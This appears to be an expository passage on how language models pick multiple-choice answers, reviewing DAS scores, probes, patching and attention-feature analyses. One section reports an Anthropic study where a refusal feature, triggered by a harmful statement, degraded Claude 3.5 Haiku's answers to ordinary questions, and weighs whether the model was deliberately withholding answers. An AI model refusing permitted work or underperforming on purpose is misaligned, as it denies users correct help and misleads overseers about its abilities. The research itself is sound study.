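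### Learning which directions to transplant

The causal model keeps position and label apart, but a network may spread both over the same numbers. Suppose that an activation consists of two numbers. Their sum is twice the answer position, and their difference encodes the label:

| Vector | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Base prompt: (5, 3) | 8, so fourth | 2 |
| Second prompt: (0, 4) | 4, so second | −4 |
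| Base prompt with the first number replaced: (0, 3) | 3 | −3 |
| Base prompt with the second number replaced: (5, 4) | 9 | 1 |
| Base prompt with only the sum replaced: (3, 1) | 4, so second | 2 |

Replacing either number alone corrupts both variables. To change the position but keep the label, we have to replace the sum of the two numbers, which corresponds to a direction in activation space rather than a single entry of the vector.

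Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such directions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as a form of activation patching in a transformed basis, which means along a new set of axes. For directions u₁ to uₖ that have length one and are at right angles to each other, the transplant is

new vector = base vector + Σ (second vector · uᵢ − base vector · uᵢ) uᵢ

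In the example, the single direction (0.71, 0.71) turns (5, 3) into (3, 1).

The directions start as random. For each pair of prompts, the researchers make the transplant at a chosen layer and token, let the rest of the model run, and compare its output with the causal model's prediction. Gradient descent then adjusts the directions to make the predicted answer more likely, while the model's weights stay fixed. Wu and colleagues had used this type of search on Alpaca.

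Mueller and colleagues used 16 directions for the position, out of 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. They used half of all directions for the label, because token identities take up more dimensions. They trained on about 300 pairs for the color questions and about 9,000 for the easier school science questions (ARC-Easy).

Their score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of test pairs for which the altered network outputs the token the causal model predicts. They left out questions that the network answered wrongly in any version. At each layer, they tried the transplant at two places, the final token and the label of the correct option, and kept the better score.

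### How well the position could be separated

These are the scores for the position in percent. The first number is the average across layers, and the second is the best layer:

| What the researchers transplant | Colors, Gemma 2 2B | Colors, Llama 3.1 8B | Science, Gemma 2 2B | Science, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 77 / 93 | 77 / 91 | 76 / 88 | 74 / 84 |
| Selected entries of the vector | 63 / 84 | 66 / 73 | 63 / 80 | 69 / 82 |
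| Selected principal components | 52 / 81 | 53 / 74 | 64 / 81 | 72 / 83 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 51 / 65 | 58 / 65 | 54 / 70 | 55 / 67 |
| The whole vector | 44 / 77 | 46 / 68 | 43 / 74 | 47 / 72 |

The three middle methods don't learn new directions. They train a mask that picks which ready-made units to transplant.

The averages are hard to interpret because they include early layers, where the model can't yet have worked out the answer, and because a transplant can reach 67% by passing the two easier kinds of pair and failing all the hard pairs, which differ in both respects. The best layers are more informative. Even if a layer scored 100% on both easier kinds, an overall score of 84% would require 52% on the hard pairs, and 93% would require 79%. So at the best layers, DAS moved the position without the letter in at least half of the hard pairs, again assuming that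 the three kinds count equally.

Sparse autoencoder features had the lowest best-layer score in every column, below even the whole vector. The mask can select every feature, so the low scores probably come from the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, which always keeps its value from the base prompt. Only DAS learns its units from the hypothesis. This gave it a small advantage at the best layer for Llama on the science questions, where DAS scored 84% and selected entries of the untransformed vector scored 82%.

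DAS averaged 94–95% for the label on the color questions and 88% on the science questions. Transplanting the whole vector reached 100% at the best layer, but that result is guaranteed at the final token in the last layer, because the vector there determines the next token.

### Where the position and the label appear

Mueller and colleagues plotted Gemma's scores by layer and token for the pairs that differ in both position and letters. DAS isolated the answer's position in the middle layers, first at the label of the correct option and then at the final token.

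Because of the causal mask, the model can store the label's position in the list at the label token, but not whether its option is correct. If a transplant changes "fourth" to "second" at this token and the model then answers B, some later component must have carried that position forward. This fits the route inferred for Chinchilla, which runs from the label through the end of the answer text to the final token. MIB's scores don't identify the heads involved.

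DAS could isolate the label at almost every layer of Gemma. This means little in the early layers, because replacing D's identity with N's at the D token has nearly the same effect as typing N in the prompt.

The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, gives the clearest evidence that the position comes first. On the color questions, transplanting the whole vector scored 99% for both the position and the label, each at its best layer. These layers must differ, because a single transplant can't make the model answer both B and N. The whole vector must carry the label at the end of the computation, so the position result comes from an earlier layer. This test used no trained search, and the order matches the patching results for Olmo.

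But the Qwen result rests on at most about 26 prompts. MIB's public test set has 50 color questions, and Qwen answered only 52% of them correctly when the labels were random letters.

### Nonlinear searches in the shared task

The open competition based on MIB also had a track for finding variables. Arad and colleagues report that one team entered, with two extensions of DAS. One passes the transplanted features through a small MLP with nonlinear functions during training, and the other uses a single nonlinear function instead of the MLP.

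On the color questions, the version with the MLP scored higher than DAS for position, averaging 81% against 77% in Llama 3.1 8B and 81% against 78% in Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Its best layer in Llama scored 94%, compared with 91% for DAS. The simpler version matched DAS in Qwen. With so few test questions, gains of three or four points are weak evidence that the method is better. The gains were larger on a test about facts such as the country a city is in, where the average for Llama rose from 58% to 70%. The team entered no results for Gemma on the color questions or for the science questions.

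Arad and colleagues warned that a flexible search might learn the variable instead of finding it in the model, and asked for more controls. The risk applies to any search trained on the desired answer, but is greater for nonlinear ones.

### Can a search find what the model doesn't use?

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted search can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that each layer's activations still identify the prompt and that some activation produces each possible output. A flexible enough transformation can then recover the prompt from the activations, do the algorithm's computation itself, and select an activation that gives the desired output.

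They also showed that this happens in practice, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the task of naming the recipient in a sentence. Nonlinear searches reached 100% accuracy even on untrained models with random weights. Linear searches came close to 100% only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy tracked the model's actual ability more closely. The nonlinear search also failed when the test sentences contained names it had not seen in training.

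These results are a good reason to trust the linear DAS scores more than the nonlinear ones. The extra network in the shared task operates only during training, so the final transplant may be less flexible than the ones in the proof, but the scores alone don't show whether it is. Researchers also have little evidence that they need nonlinear searches here. The 2025 paper *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported no known case in which a pretrained large language model stores such a variable nonlinearly.

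But linear searches can mislead too, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argued with a thought experiment in *Parasite Features*. Take a model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. Add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Suppose, with invented values, that the neuron is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and that the activation along the direction that controls the verb is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. A search can pick a direction halfway between the two. Transplanting the activation along it from a sentence about a woman to one about a man changes the value on the verb direction from −1 to 2, and the model writes "are". Gender then seems to control the verb's number, although the model never uses gender for this.

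They call the result a parasite feature, and found real examples in subject-verb agreement and two-digit addition using searches slightly more flexible than the one in MIB. They did not report one for multiple-choice questions, where a parasite feature might link an unused record of the answer's position to a separate direction that makes the model output B.

MIB includes evidence that DAS doesn't find every variable it looks for. Mueller and colleagues searched for the carried one in two-digit addition, again with 16 directions. The best layer scored 35% in Gemma, no better than chance, and 65% in Llama. The search in Llama failed with randomly paired sums, although it had looked successful when the paired sums differed only in whether there was a carry. In those pairs the carry also determined the tens digit of the answer, and the search had probably found that digit instead.

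The multiple-choice test may have a similar weakness. In all of Mueller and colleagues' examples, the base prompt has the labels A to D, so transplanting "second" should always produce B. A model or parasite that turns "second" directly into B, without using the labels in the prompt, would pass. Swapping the roles of the two prompts would be a stricter test. If the base prompt had the labels M to P, transplanting "second" from an A to D prompt should produce N.

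Wiegreffe and colleagues had found that Olmo and Qwen lean towards the letters A to D in intermediate layers even when the options have other letters. A variable that DAS identifies as "second" could therefore partly represent "B".

Leaving out wrong answers makes this harder to check. Some filtering is necessary, since the expected result of a transplant is unclear if the model originally chose the wrong option. But unusual labels caused many of the errors, so the filter removes cases in which looking up the label may have failed. Gemma answered 79% of the science questions correctly in their original form, but only 55% when both the letters and the answer position had changed, so its science scores describe at most 55% of the questions.

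### What this means for the "Nth item" explanation

The MIB results support the 2023 explanation's central idea that a model can represent the answer's position separately from its letter. They also help explain why Chinchilla's results were messier. Lieberum and colleagues found their three directions using only prompts labelled A to D, whereas DAS trained on pairs that included random letters, so it could favor directions that work for both kinds of label. This makes it more likely that Chinchilla's heads combined a general feature for position with a feature for particular letters, which is the explanation Lieberum and colleagues preferred.

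This result does not confirm the account of the correct letter heads. Mueller and colleagues transplanted parts of the residual stream, and did not test whether any head matches a position at the final token with a position at a label. They also point out that their score tests a single variable and not the whole causal model, so a good score for position does not show that the lookup in step 2 works as described.

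The evidence also covers only models of up to 8 billion parameters. Chinchilla had trouble with digits as labels, while Llama 3.1 8B answered 94% of the color questions correctly when the labels were digits. A clean position variable in Llama might therefore reflect better training on multiple-choice formats, and Chinchilla might not have had one as clean.

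## Testing whether models mark each option as correct or incorrect

The first step of MIB's two-step program is a black box that returns the correct option's position, so the program doesn't explain how a model picks that option. One hypothesis is that the model evaluates each option as it processes it and writes a mark into the residual stream at the end of the option, indicating whether it is correct. An attention head at the final token would then only need to find the option marked correct.

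In the question about the green door, the key at the end of option B would contain something like "this one is correct". The query would match any key marked correct, so it could be the same for every question. Lieberum and colleagues had speculated instead that a content gatherer's query contains a compressed form of the question. The query and the key at option B would then both contain something like "green", and the head itself would match them. The head attends to option B in both cases, so its attention pattern can't show which account is true.

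### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

To choose between these accounts, we need to know why a head attends to an option, which attribution graphs leave out but the feature-pair method of Kamath and colleagues can show. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, which approximates the vector at each token as a sum:

vector = constant part + (activation × direction, for every active feature) + error

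The activation measures how strongly a feature is present at that token. The constant part is the same on every prompt, and the error is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

Before the softmax, a head's score for attending from one token to another is

score = (vector at the query token) · W · (vector at the key token)

where W is a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. If we replace both vectors with their sums and multiply out, we get one term for every pair of parts, and the terms add up to the full score. A researcher can then sort the terms by size to see which pairs made the head attend.

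Suppose the question is when World War II ended, and the options are 1776, 1945 and 1865. With invented numbers, a head's scores at the final token might break down like this:

| Query part × key part | 1776 | 1945 | 1865 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant part × "correct answer" | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| "Multiple-choice answer comes next" × "correct answer" | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Constant part × "year" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
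| Score | 0.6 | 4.6 | 0.6 |

The "year" feature adds the same amount to every option, so it doesn't affect the choice among them. The lead of 4 comes entirely from the "correct answer" feature. After the softmax, the leading option gets about 96% of the attention that goes to the three options.

The method explains attention scores, but a head copies according to its attention weights. Because the softmax computes each token's weight relative to the scores of all tokens, a head may attend to one option mainly because something lowered another option's score. Kamath and colleagues could see such negative terms but had no automatic way to identify the important ones.

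They also had to find out which heads to examine. For each link between a feature at one token and a feature at a later token, they calculated how much each head contributed:

contribution of a head = source activation × target activation × strength × attention weight

Here the strength measures how well the head's value and output matrices turn the source feature into the target feature.

### A question about World War II

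Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the question above, and it answered B. They had a hypothesis about how it did this:

1. The model copies the letter B forward to the token 1945.
2. A "correct answer" feature becomes active at 1945.
3. At the final token, a head's query matches this feature, and the head copies the B.
4. The B at the final token makes later heads attend to the label B.

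Steps 1, 3 and 4 resemble the likely route from answer text to label in Chinchilla. Step 2 adds an explanation of how the content gatherers find the right option.

A fairly small group of heads carried the information from option B. In these heads' attention scores, "correct answer" features at the keys interacted with the constant part of the query and with the part indicating that the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues concluded that the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any text, and do so more strongly when the model has to answer a multiple-choice question. Neither part of the query relates to the war, as we would expect if the keys contain the information about whether an option is correct.

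They then steered the feature, meaning they artificially strengthened or weakened it while the model ran. They first weakened "correct answer" on option B alone, then also strengthened it on option A or C. They reported that the resulting changes in the model's answer confirmed the mechanism.

This is causal evidence that the mark can change the answer, but it comes from one question. It also doesn't show exactly where the mark is, because the researchers steered every token from the start of one option's answer text up to the start of the next option's answer text, including the closing newline and the next option's label.

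How the model produces the mark is less clear. The "correct answer" features seemed to combine a feature for 1945 as the end of the war with features for "end of World War 2" in the question, but the autoencoder's errors hid the details.

A simpler case in the same paper suggests how a model could compute such a verdict. Haiku answers yes when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and no when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found two sets of heads that check the match directly, though they had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare. Both sets attend from the colour word back to the banana, "concordance heads" when the colour fits and "discordance heads" when it doesn't. Replacing the yellow feature with a red one in these heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no.

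The same heads seemed to check sums. For "18+5=23", a feature for numbers that are 5 apart was active at 23 and matched the 5, so the heads detected a relation between the numbers without adding them. If similar heads evaluate multiple-choice options, they have to attend from the option back to the question, so the question must come first.

### A marked answer that the model does not give

In their study of harmful intent, Anthropic researchers also used the "correct answer" feature to test whether Claude 3.5 Haiku still represents the right answer when it outputs the wrong one. The model's accuracy on 129 two-option questions in that study fell to 48.1%.

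With the harmful statement, the feature was weaker on the right option than before, but in about 93% of cases it was still stronger there than on the wrong option. So the model mostly still marked the right option as correct, although it got about half the questions wrong. This reading depends on the researchers' name for the feature, which they used as a stand-in for what the model internally takes to be true.

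Anthropic then checked whether the answer selection heads still attended to the right option, which would mean that a later component had reversed the choice. The heads instead gave the right and wrong options similar attention, often slightly more to the wrong one.

The cause was the refusal feature in the heads' queries, which on ordinary text is active where the model notices a harmful request and offers something else. Its interaction with harm-detection features in the keys was 3.4 standard deviations below the mean for 1,000 random pairs of features. It had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" feature, so the refusal did not act on the "correct" mark itself.

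Weakening the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93% even when the researchers did it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads. The mark also favoured the right option on 93% of questions. We would expect these figures to match if the heads follow the mark once nothing interferes, but Anthropic did not report whether the remaining errors were on the questions where the mark did not favour the right option.

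The result also suggests that the model isn't deliberately withholding answers. A model that reliably identified the right answer and then avoided it would score close to 0% on two-option questions. The score of 48.1% is about what guessing would give, which fits heads whose attention has become muddled.

The harm-detection feature was harder to control. Weakening it on the right option did not consistently restore the answer, but strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Anthropic suggested that harm detection may be spread over more layers and features than refusal. The base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, still scored 100% with the harmful statements, but the researchers could not say how the later training produced the effect.

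### Probes at the end of each option

Anthropic's evidence comes from a model that outsiders can't examine. Wong and colleagues looked for correctness marks in two open models, Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that compute

probability that the option is correct = sigmoid(w · activation + b)

where the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Training sets the vector w and the number b, while the language model stays fixed. The activation comes from the option-end token.

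The researchers trained a probe for each layer on 90% of 2,365 school science questions and tested it on the rest. They avoided training on the colour questions, where the right option repeats a word from the question.

They measured how often the probe scored the correct option highest of the four, where guessing gives 25%. They also measured the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct option above a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. Both measures were low in the early layers, rose through the middle layers and stayed high to the end. The science probes also worked on the colour questions without further training. Both measures were perfect from layer 12 to 27 in Llama and from layer 20 to 35 in Qwen.

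The transfer suggests that the probes detect something more general than the subject of a question, though it may still be specific to the prompt format, which was the same in both tests. Wong and colleagues described the probe's target both as the correct option and as the option the model will select. On questions that a model nearly always answers correctly, these are almost always the same, so the probe could be detecting which option the model will choose instead of which one it judges correct.

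Wong and colleagues used a second set of probes to look for the overall decision. They trained a four-way classifier to identify the correct option from activations at the tokens after the options, from the newline that ends the last option to the open bracket. At the newline, the classifier could identify the correct option in the middle layers. At the tokens of "Answer: (", it did poorly until the later layers, where it improved sharply.

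A probe that outputs "B" may have read either the letter or the position. The researchers separated the two by giving the options new letters without retraining the probe. Suppose the options are now (C) red, (A) green, (D) white and (B) black. If the probe reads the position, it still outputs B, because green is second. If it reads the letter, it outputs A. They found:

| Where the probe reads | Agreement with the position | Agreement with the new letter |
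|---|---|---|
| Newline after the last option | High in the middle layers | Collapses in all layers |
| "Answer: (" | Collapses near the output | Rises late, almost to 100% |

Wong and colleagues concluded that the models first select an option by its position in the list, right after reading the last option, and link it to a letter only when they are about to answer. Mueller and colleagues found the same order in Gemma, with the position appearing before the label.

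### Moving the mark to another option

Wong and colleagues then used patching to test whether the models rely on what the probes read. Take an original prompt in which option A is green and option B is red, so the answer is A. They made two kinds of altered prompt:

- swapped letters: (B) green, (A) red
- swapped texts: (A) red, (B) green

The answer to both is B. They ran the model on an altered prompt, replaced activations at the option-end tokens with those from the original and measured how much of A's original logit returned:

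faithfulness = (logit of A after patching − logit of A in the altered run) / (logit of A in the original run − logit of A in the altered run)

If A's logit is 12 in the original run, 4 in the altered run and 10 after the patch, the faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75. This measure uses only one letter's logit, so it doesn't show whether B's logit fell.

They replaced either the whole activation vector or only the part along the probe's direction w. They could match options by answer text, so that green's activation goes to green, or by label, so that the activation from option A goes to whichever option now has the letter A, which is red.

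| Altered prompt | Matched by | Llama, probe direction | Llama, whole vector | Qwen, probe direction | Qwen, whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters | Answer text | −0.01 | 1.02 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Swapped letters | Label | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Swapped texts | Answer text | −0.28 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Swapped texts | Label | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.91 |

In the probe-direction columns, matching by label works much better than matching by text. Wong and colleagues took this to mean that the direction is coupled to the label, but a correctness mark that carries no information about letters predicts the same pattern. Matching by text replaces green's "correct" mark with another "correct" mark, so nothing should change. Matching by label puts the "correct" mark on red and the "incorrect" mark on green, so the model should choose red, whose letter is A. These scores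 are therefore good evidence that the mark influences the answer, especially in Llama, but weak evidence that it is coupled to the letter.

Patching the whole vectors gives more evidence about letters. When the letters change places, green is still the first option and correct, so its activations at the newline differ mainly in the letter. Putting the original vectors back, matched by text, restored all of A's logit in Llama and about three-quarters of it in Qwen. The simplest explanation is that the newline token holds a copy of the letter, which later heads fetch. Lieberum and colleagues had first expected this, and it is step 1 of the World War II hypothesis. The result fits less well with a model that fetches only the position and looks up the letter afterwards, though a model could do both.

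The probe for the new letters failed at the newline after the last option. This doesn't contradict the patching result, because the patch changed the newlines of the two options that had swapped places.

When the researchers swapped the option texts and matched by label, they restored the exact vectors that Llama's newlines had in the original prompt. A's logit still recovered only 18% of the way, which is hard to explain. Wong and colleagues suggested that the restored vectors conflicted with the surrounding text, where red was still option A. Changing only the probe direction, which left most of the vector intact, worked better.

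### Why a readable signal may not control the answer

In a similar experiment, they replaced the part of the activation that the four-way probe reads, at one of the tokens after the options. The patch had almost no effect on the answer at the newline after the last option, even though the probe could identify the winning position there. It also had almost no effect at the word "Answer". The effect grew at the colon and rose sharply at the open bracket, where faithfulness exceeded 1, meaning that A's logit was higher than in the original run.

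The open bracket is the final token, so a signal there that separates the four letters is close to the output and will affect it. The failure at the newline is more informative. Wong and colleagues concluded that the position stored at the newline does not determine the output, and that the model converts its judgements into an answer only after the word "Answer".

The route through the heads may explain this. Suppose C is correct. The newline after option C holds the mark, and a probe can also read "third" from the newline after option D. If heads at the final token attend to the newline that holds the mark, they read from C's newline and not D's, so altering the copy at D's newline changes nothing. The marks at the earlier newlines still indicate the altered prompt's answer.

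A patch can also fail because it changes too few directions. Wong and colleagues warned that this could happen with the single-direction patch, since a judgement about an option may occupy several dimensions. This can't explain why the four-way patch failed at the last newline, because that patch changes more directions than the successful one. The position in the prompt seems to matter more here than the number of directions.

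Claude 3.5 Haiku's responses to prompts with harmful intent show another way a readable signal can fail to determine the answer. The mark was where the heads attended, and it raised the right option's score as usual, but other pairs of features outweighed it. A probe at that token would have identified the right option in most cases, but the model would have given the wrong one in half of them.

Models may not use some of the signals that can be read from their activations. Chen (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, sorted sparse autoencoder features of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B by whether they differed between right and wrong answers, between confident and uncertain ones, or both. Suppressing most of the features that tracked only wrong answers barely changed accuracy, although their activations differed measurably. Suppressing those that tracked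 only uncertainty greatly reduced accuracy.

Three of Chen's features, from one middle layer, predicted whether the model's answer was right with an AUC of about 0.79. When the model declined to answer questions on which these features signalled an error, its accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, though it then answered only 53% of the questions. Suppressing such features improved accuracy by only 1.1%. These features concern whether the model's own answer will be right, not whether each of four options is correct, so this is only a parallel. But it shows that we can find a signal, and even use it, without learning whether the model depends on it.

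### When the question comes after the options

The mark hypothesis requires the model to recognise the right option as it reads it. *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is sometimes impossible. For example, if the question is which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, a model that has read only "rock" can't know whether rock wins, because that depends on the second option. An important detail, or the question itself, could also come after the options.

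The rock-paper-scissors case rules out less than it seems to. By the end of the second option, the model has read both hands and could store there which option is correct, even if it is the first. That would be a mark on the list, like the winning position that Wong and colleagues found at the last newline. If the question comes last, the model can't do this, because the causal mask prevents the question from affecting the options' activations.

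The post's author tested Llama models with prompts that put the question either before or after the four options. Both versions had the same one-line introduction and ended in "Answer: (". The questions came from four sets: school science (ARC-Easy), adding two single-digit numbers, matching a word to its definition, and finding a given word among the options.

Llama 3.1 70B Instruct answered 98.6% of the science questions correctly with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on definitions and Llama 3.2 3B on finding a word also scored above 90% in both orders. For these three combinations of model and task, the author calculated each head's direct effect on the correct answer, as Lieberum and colleagues had done, and listed the heads that supplied 80% of the total.

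For both orders, the strongest heads were the same and ranked the same way, and very few heads appeared on only one list. The lists included heads that attend to the correct label, heads that attend to the newline after the correct option, late heads that attend to the end of the prompt, and heads that favour a single letter. Apart from the newline heads, these groups are similar to those in Chinchilla. The author concluded that the models mainly use a mechanism other than correctness marks, since marks can't exist when the options come first.

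This conclusion rests on lists of direct effects. The heads on these lists write the answer to the output, and they may do the same last step however the model found the option. In Chinchilla, the main content gatherer had a small direct effect but a very large total effect, so the lists could miss a difference between the two orders in how such heads find the right option. The newline heads are stronger evidence for the author's view, because when the options come first, these heads can't be relying on a mark and their query must contain something about the question.

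The accuracy results are less uniform than the results for the heads. The author expected accuracy to be lower with the options first if marks contributed much, and considered the actual difference small. It was small for the three combinations above, which the author had chosen because the models did well in both orders, but it could be large elsewhere. With the options first instead of the question, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 91.6% to 55.2% on one set of questions, and the 70B Instruct model fell from 80.8% to 44.4% on a set other than the science questions. Accuracy could also rise with the options first, as when Llama 3.1 8B Instruct went from 41.8% to 74.8% on one set.

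We would expect these large drops if the models rely partly on marks, but the drops could have other causes. Exams rarely put the options first, so the models have seen the format less often. They also have to go back and compare the options after reading the question. The comparison of heads covers only cases in which the model did well without marks, so it may miss the cases in which marks matter most.

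A model may roughly judge the options before it sees the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models the options without the question. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the models did better than always giving the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points. So good accuracy on science questions when the options come first doesn't completely rule out that models mark each option as correct or incorrect. The test with a given word gives clearer evidence, because the options don't reveal which word the question will name.

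The author acknowledged most of these limits. The experiment covered only the Llama 3 family, and a list of heads by direct effect is an incomplete description of the mechanism. A circuit that uses marks might work through indirect effects, or might use the same heads as one that doesn't. The theoretical argument also does not rule out that marks help some other mechanism on particular questions.

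The model could plausibly use the same heads for both, because an attention score is a sum over many pairs of features. A head can add the "correct answer" pair when a mark exists and rely on pairs about content when it doesn't. Luger and colleagues saw similar flexibility in Haiku's answer selection head across different kinds of text.

### An experiment that would separate the two accounts

Much of the evidence fits both accounts, the one in which the keys mark each option as correct or incorrect and the one in which the query contains the question and is matched to the options' content. Both predict that heads attend from the final token to the end of the right option, and that later heads turn the choice into a letter. Both explain why the select-and-copy heads described by Tulchinskii and colleagues can answer questions by themselves, because either a mark or matching content could produce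 a high match between query and key. A probe that finds correctness at the option-end tokens doesn't distinguish the accounts either, because the model could compute correctness there and still choose by matching content.

They differ in which vector changes with the question. To test this, a researcher could use two prompts with the same options (red, green, white and black) and different questions, one about a green door and one about a white door. The researcher would run the green prompt but give the heads that select the option their queries or their keys from the white prompt. Each account predicts an answer:

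| Order | What comes from the white prompt | If the keys contain a mark | If the query contains the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question first | Queries at the final token | Green | White |
| Question first | Keys at the option ends | White | Green |
| Options first | Queries at the final token | White | White |
| Options first | Keys at the option ends | Green | Green |

The last two rows serve as a control. With the options first, the two prompts are identical up to the question, so the keys are identical and exchanging them has no effect. Only the query can determine which option the head chooses. If exchanging queries works in that order but not with the question first, the same heads use marks when these are available and match content otherwise.

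The researcher would need to swap the vectors in the earliest heads that bring the choice to the final token, because under both accounts later heads' queries would already contain the answer's position or letter. The researcher would also have to change several heads together, because others may compensate. In a different test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kamath and colleagues had to steer roughly 3–10% of all heads to change a prediction, and less than half as many when they kept the other heads' attention fixed.

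Sen Sharma and colleagues ran the query part of this experiment by moving queries between prompts in a 70-billion-parameter Llama. This usually switched the answer when the question came last but not when it came first, as we would expect from heads that do both. The task was to pick out a fruit or a vehicle, so the model could judge each item by itself. Exam questions often require comparing options, and the model may then depend more on the query.

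The closest evidence about the keys comes from patching along the probe's direction to move the mark between two options. This recovered 75–87% of the letter's logit in Llama 3.2 3B, but only 38–45% in Qwen3 8B. More than half of the effect in Qwen must therefore come from other directions at the same tokens or from a query that contains part of the question.
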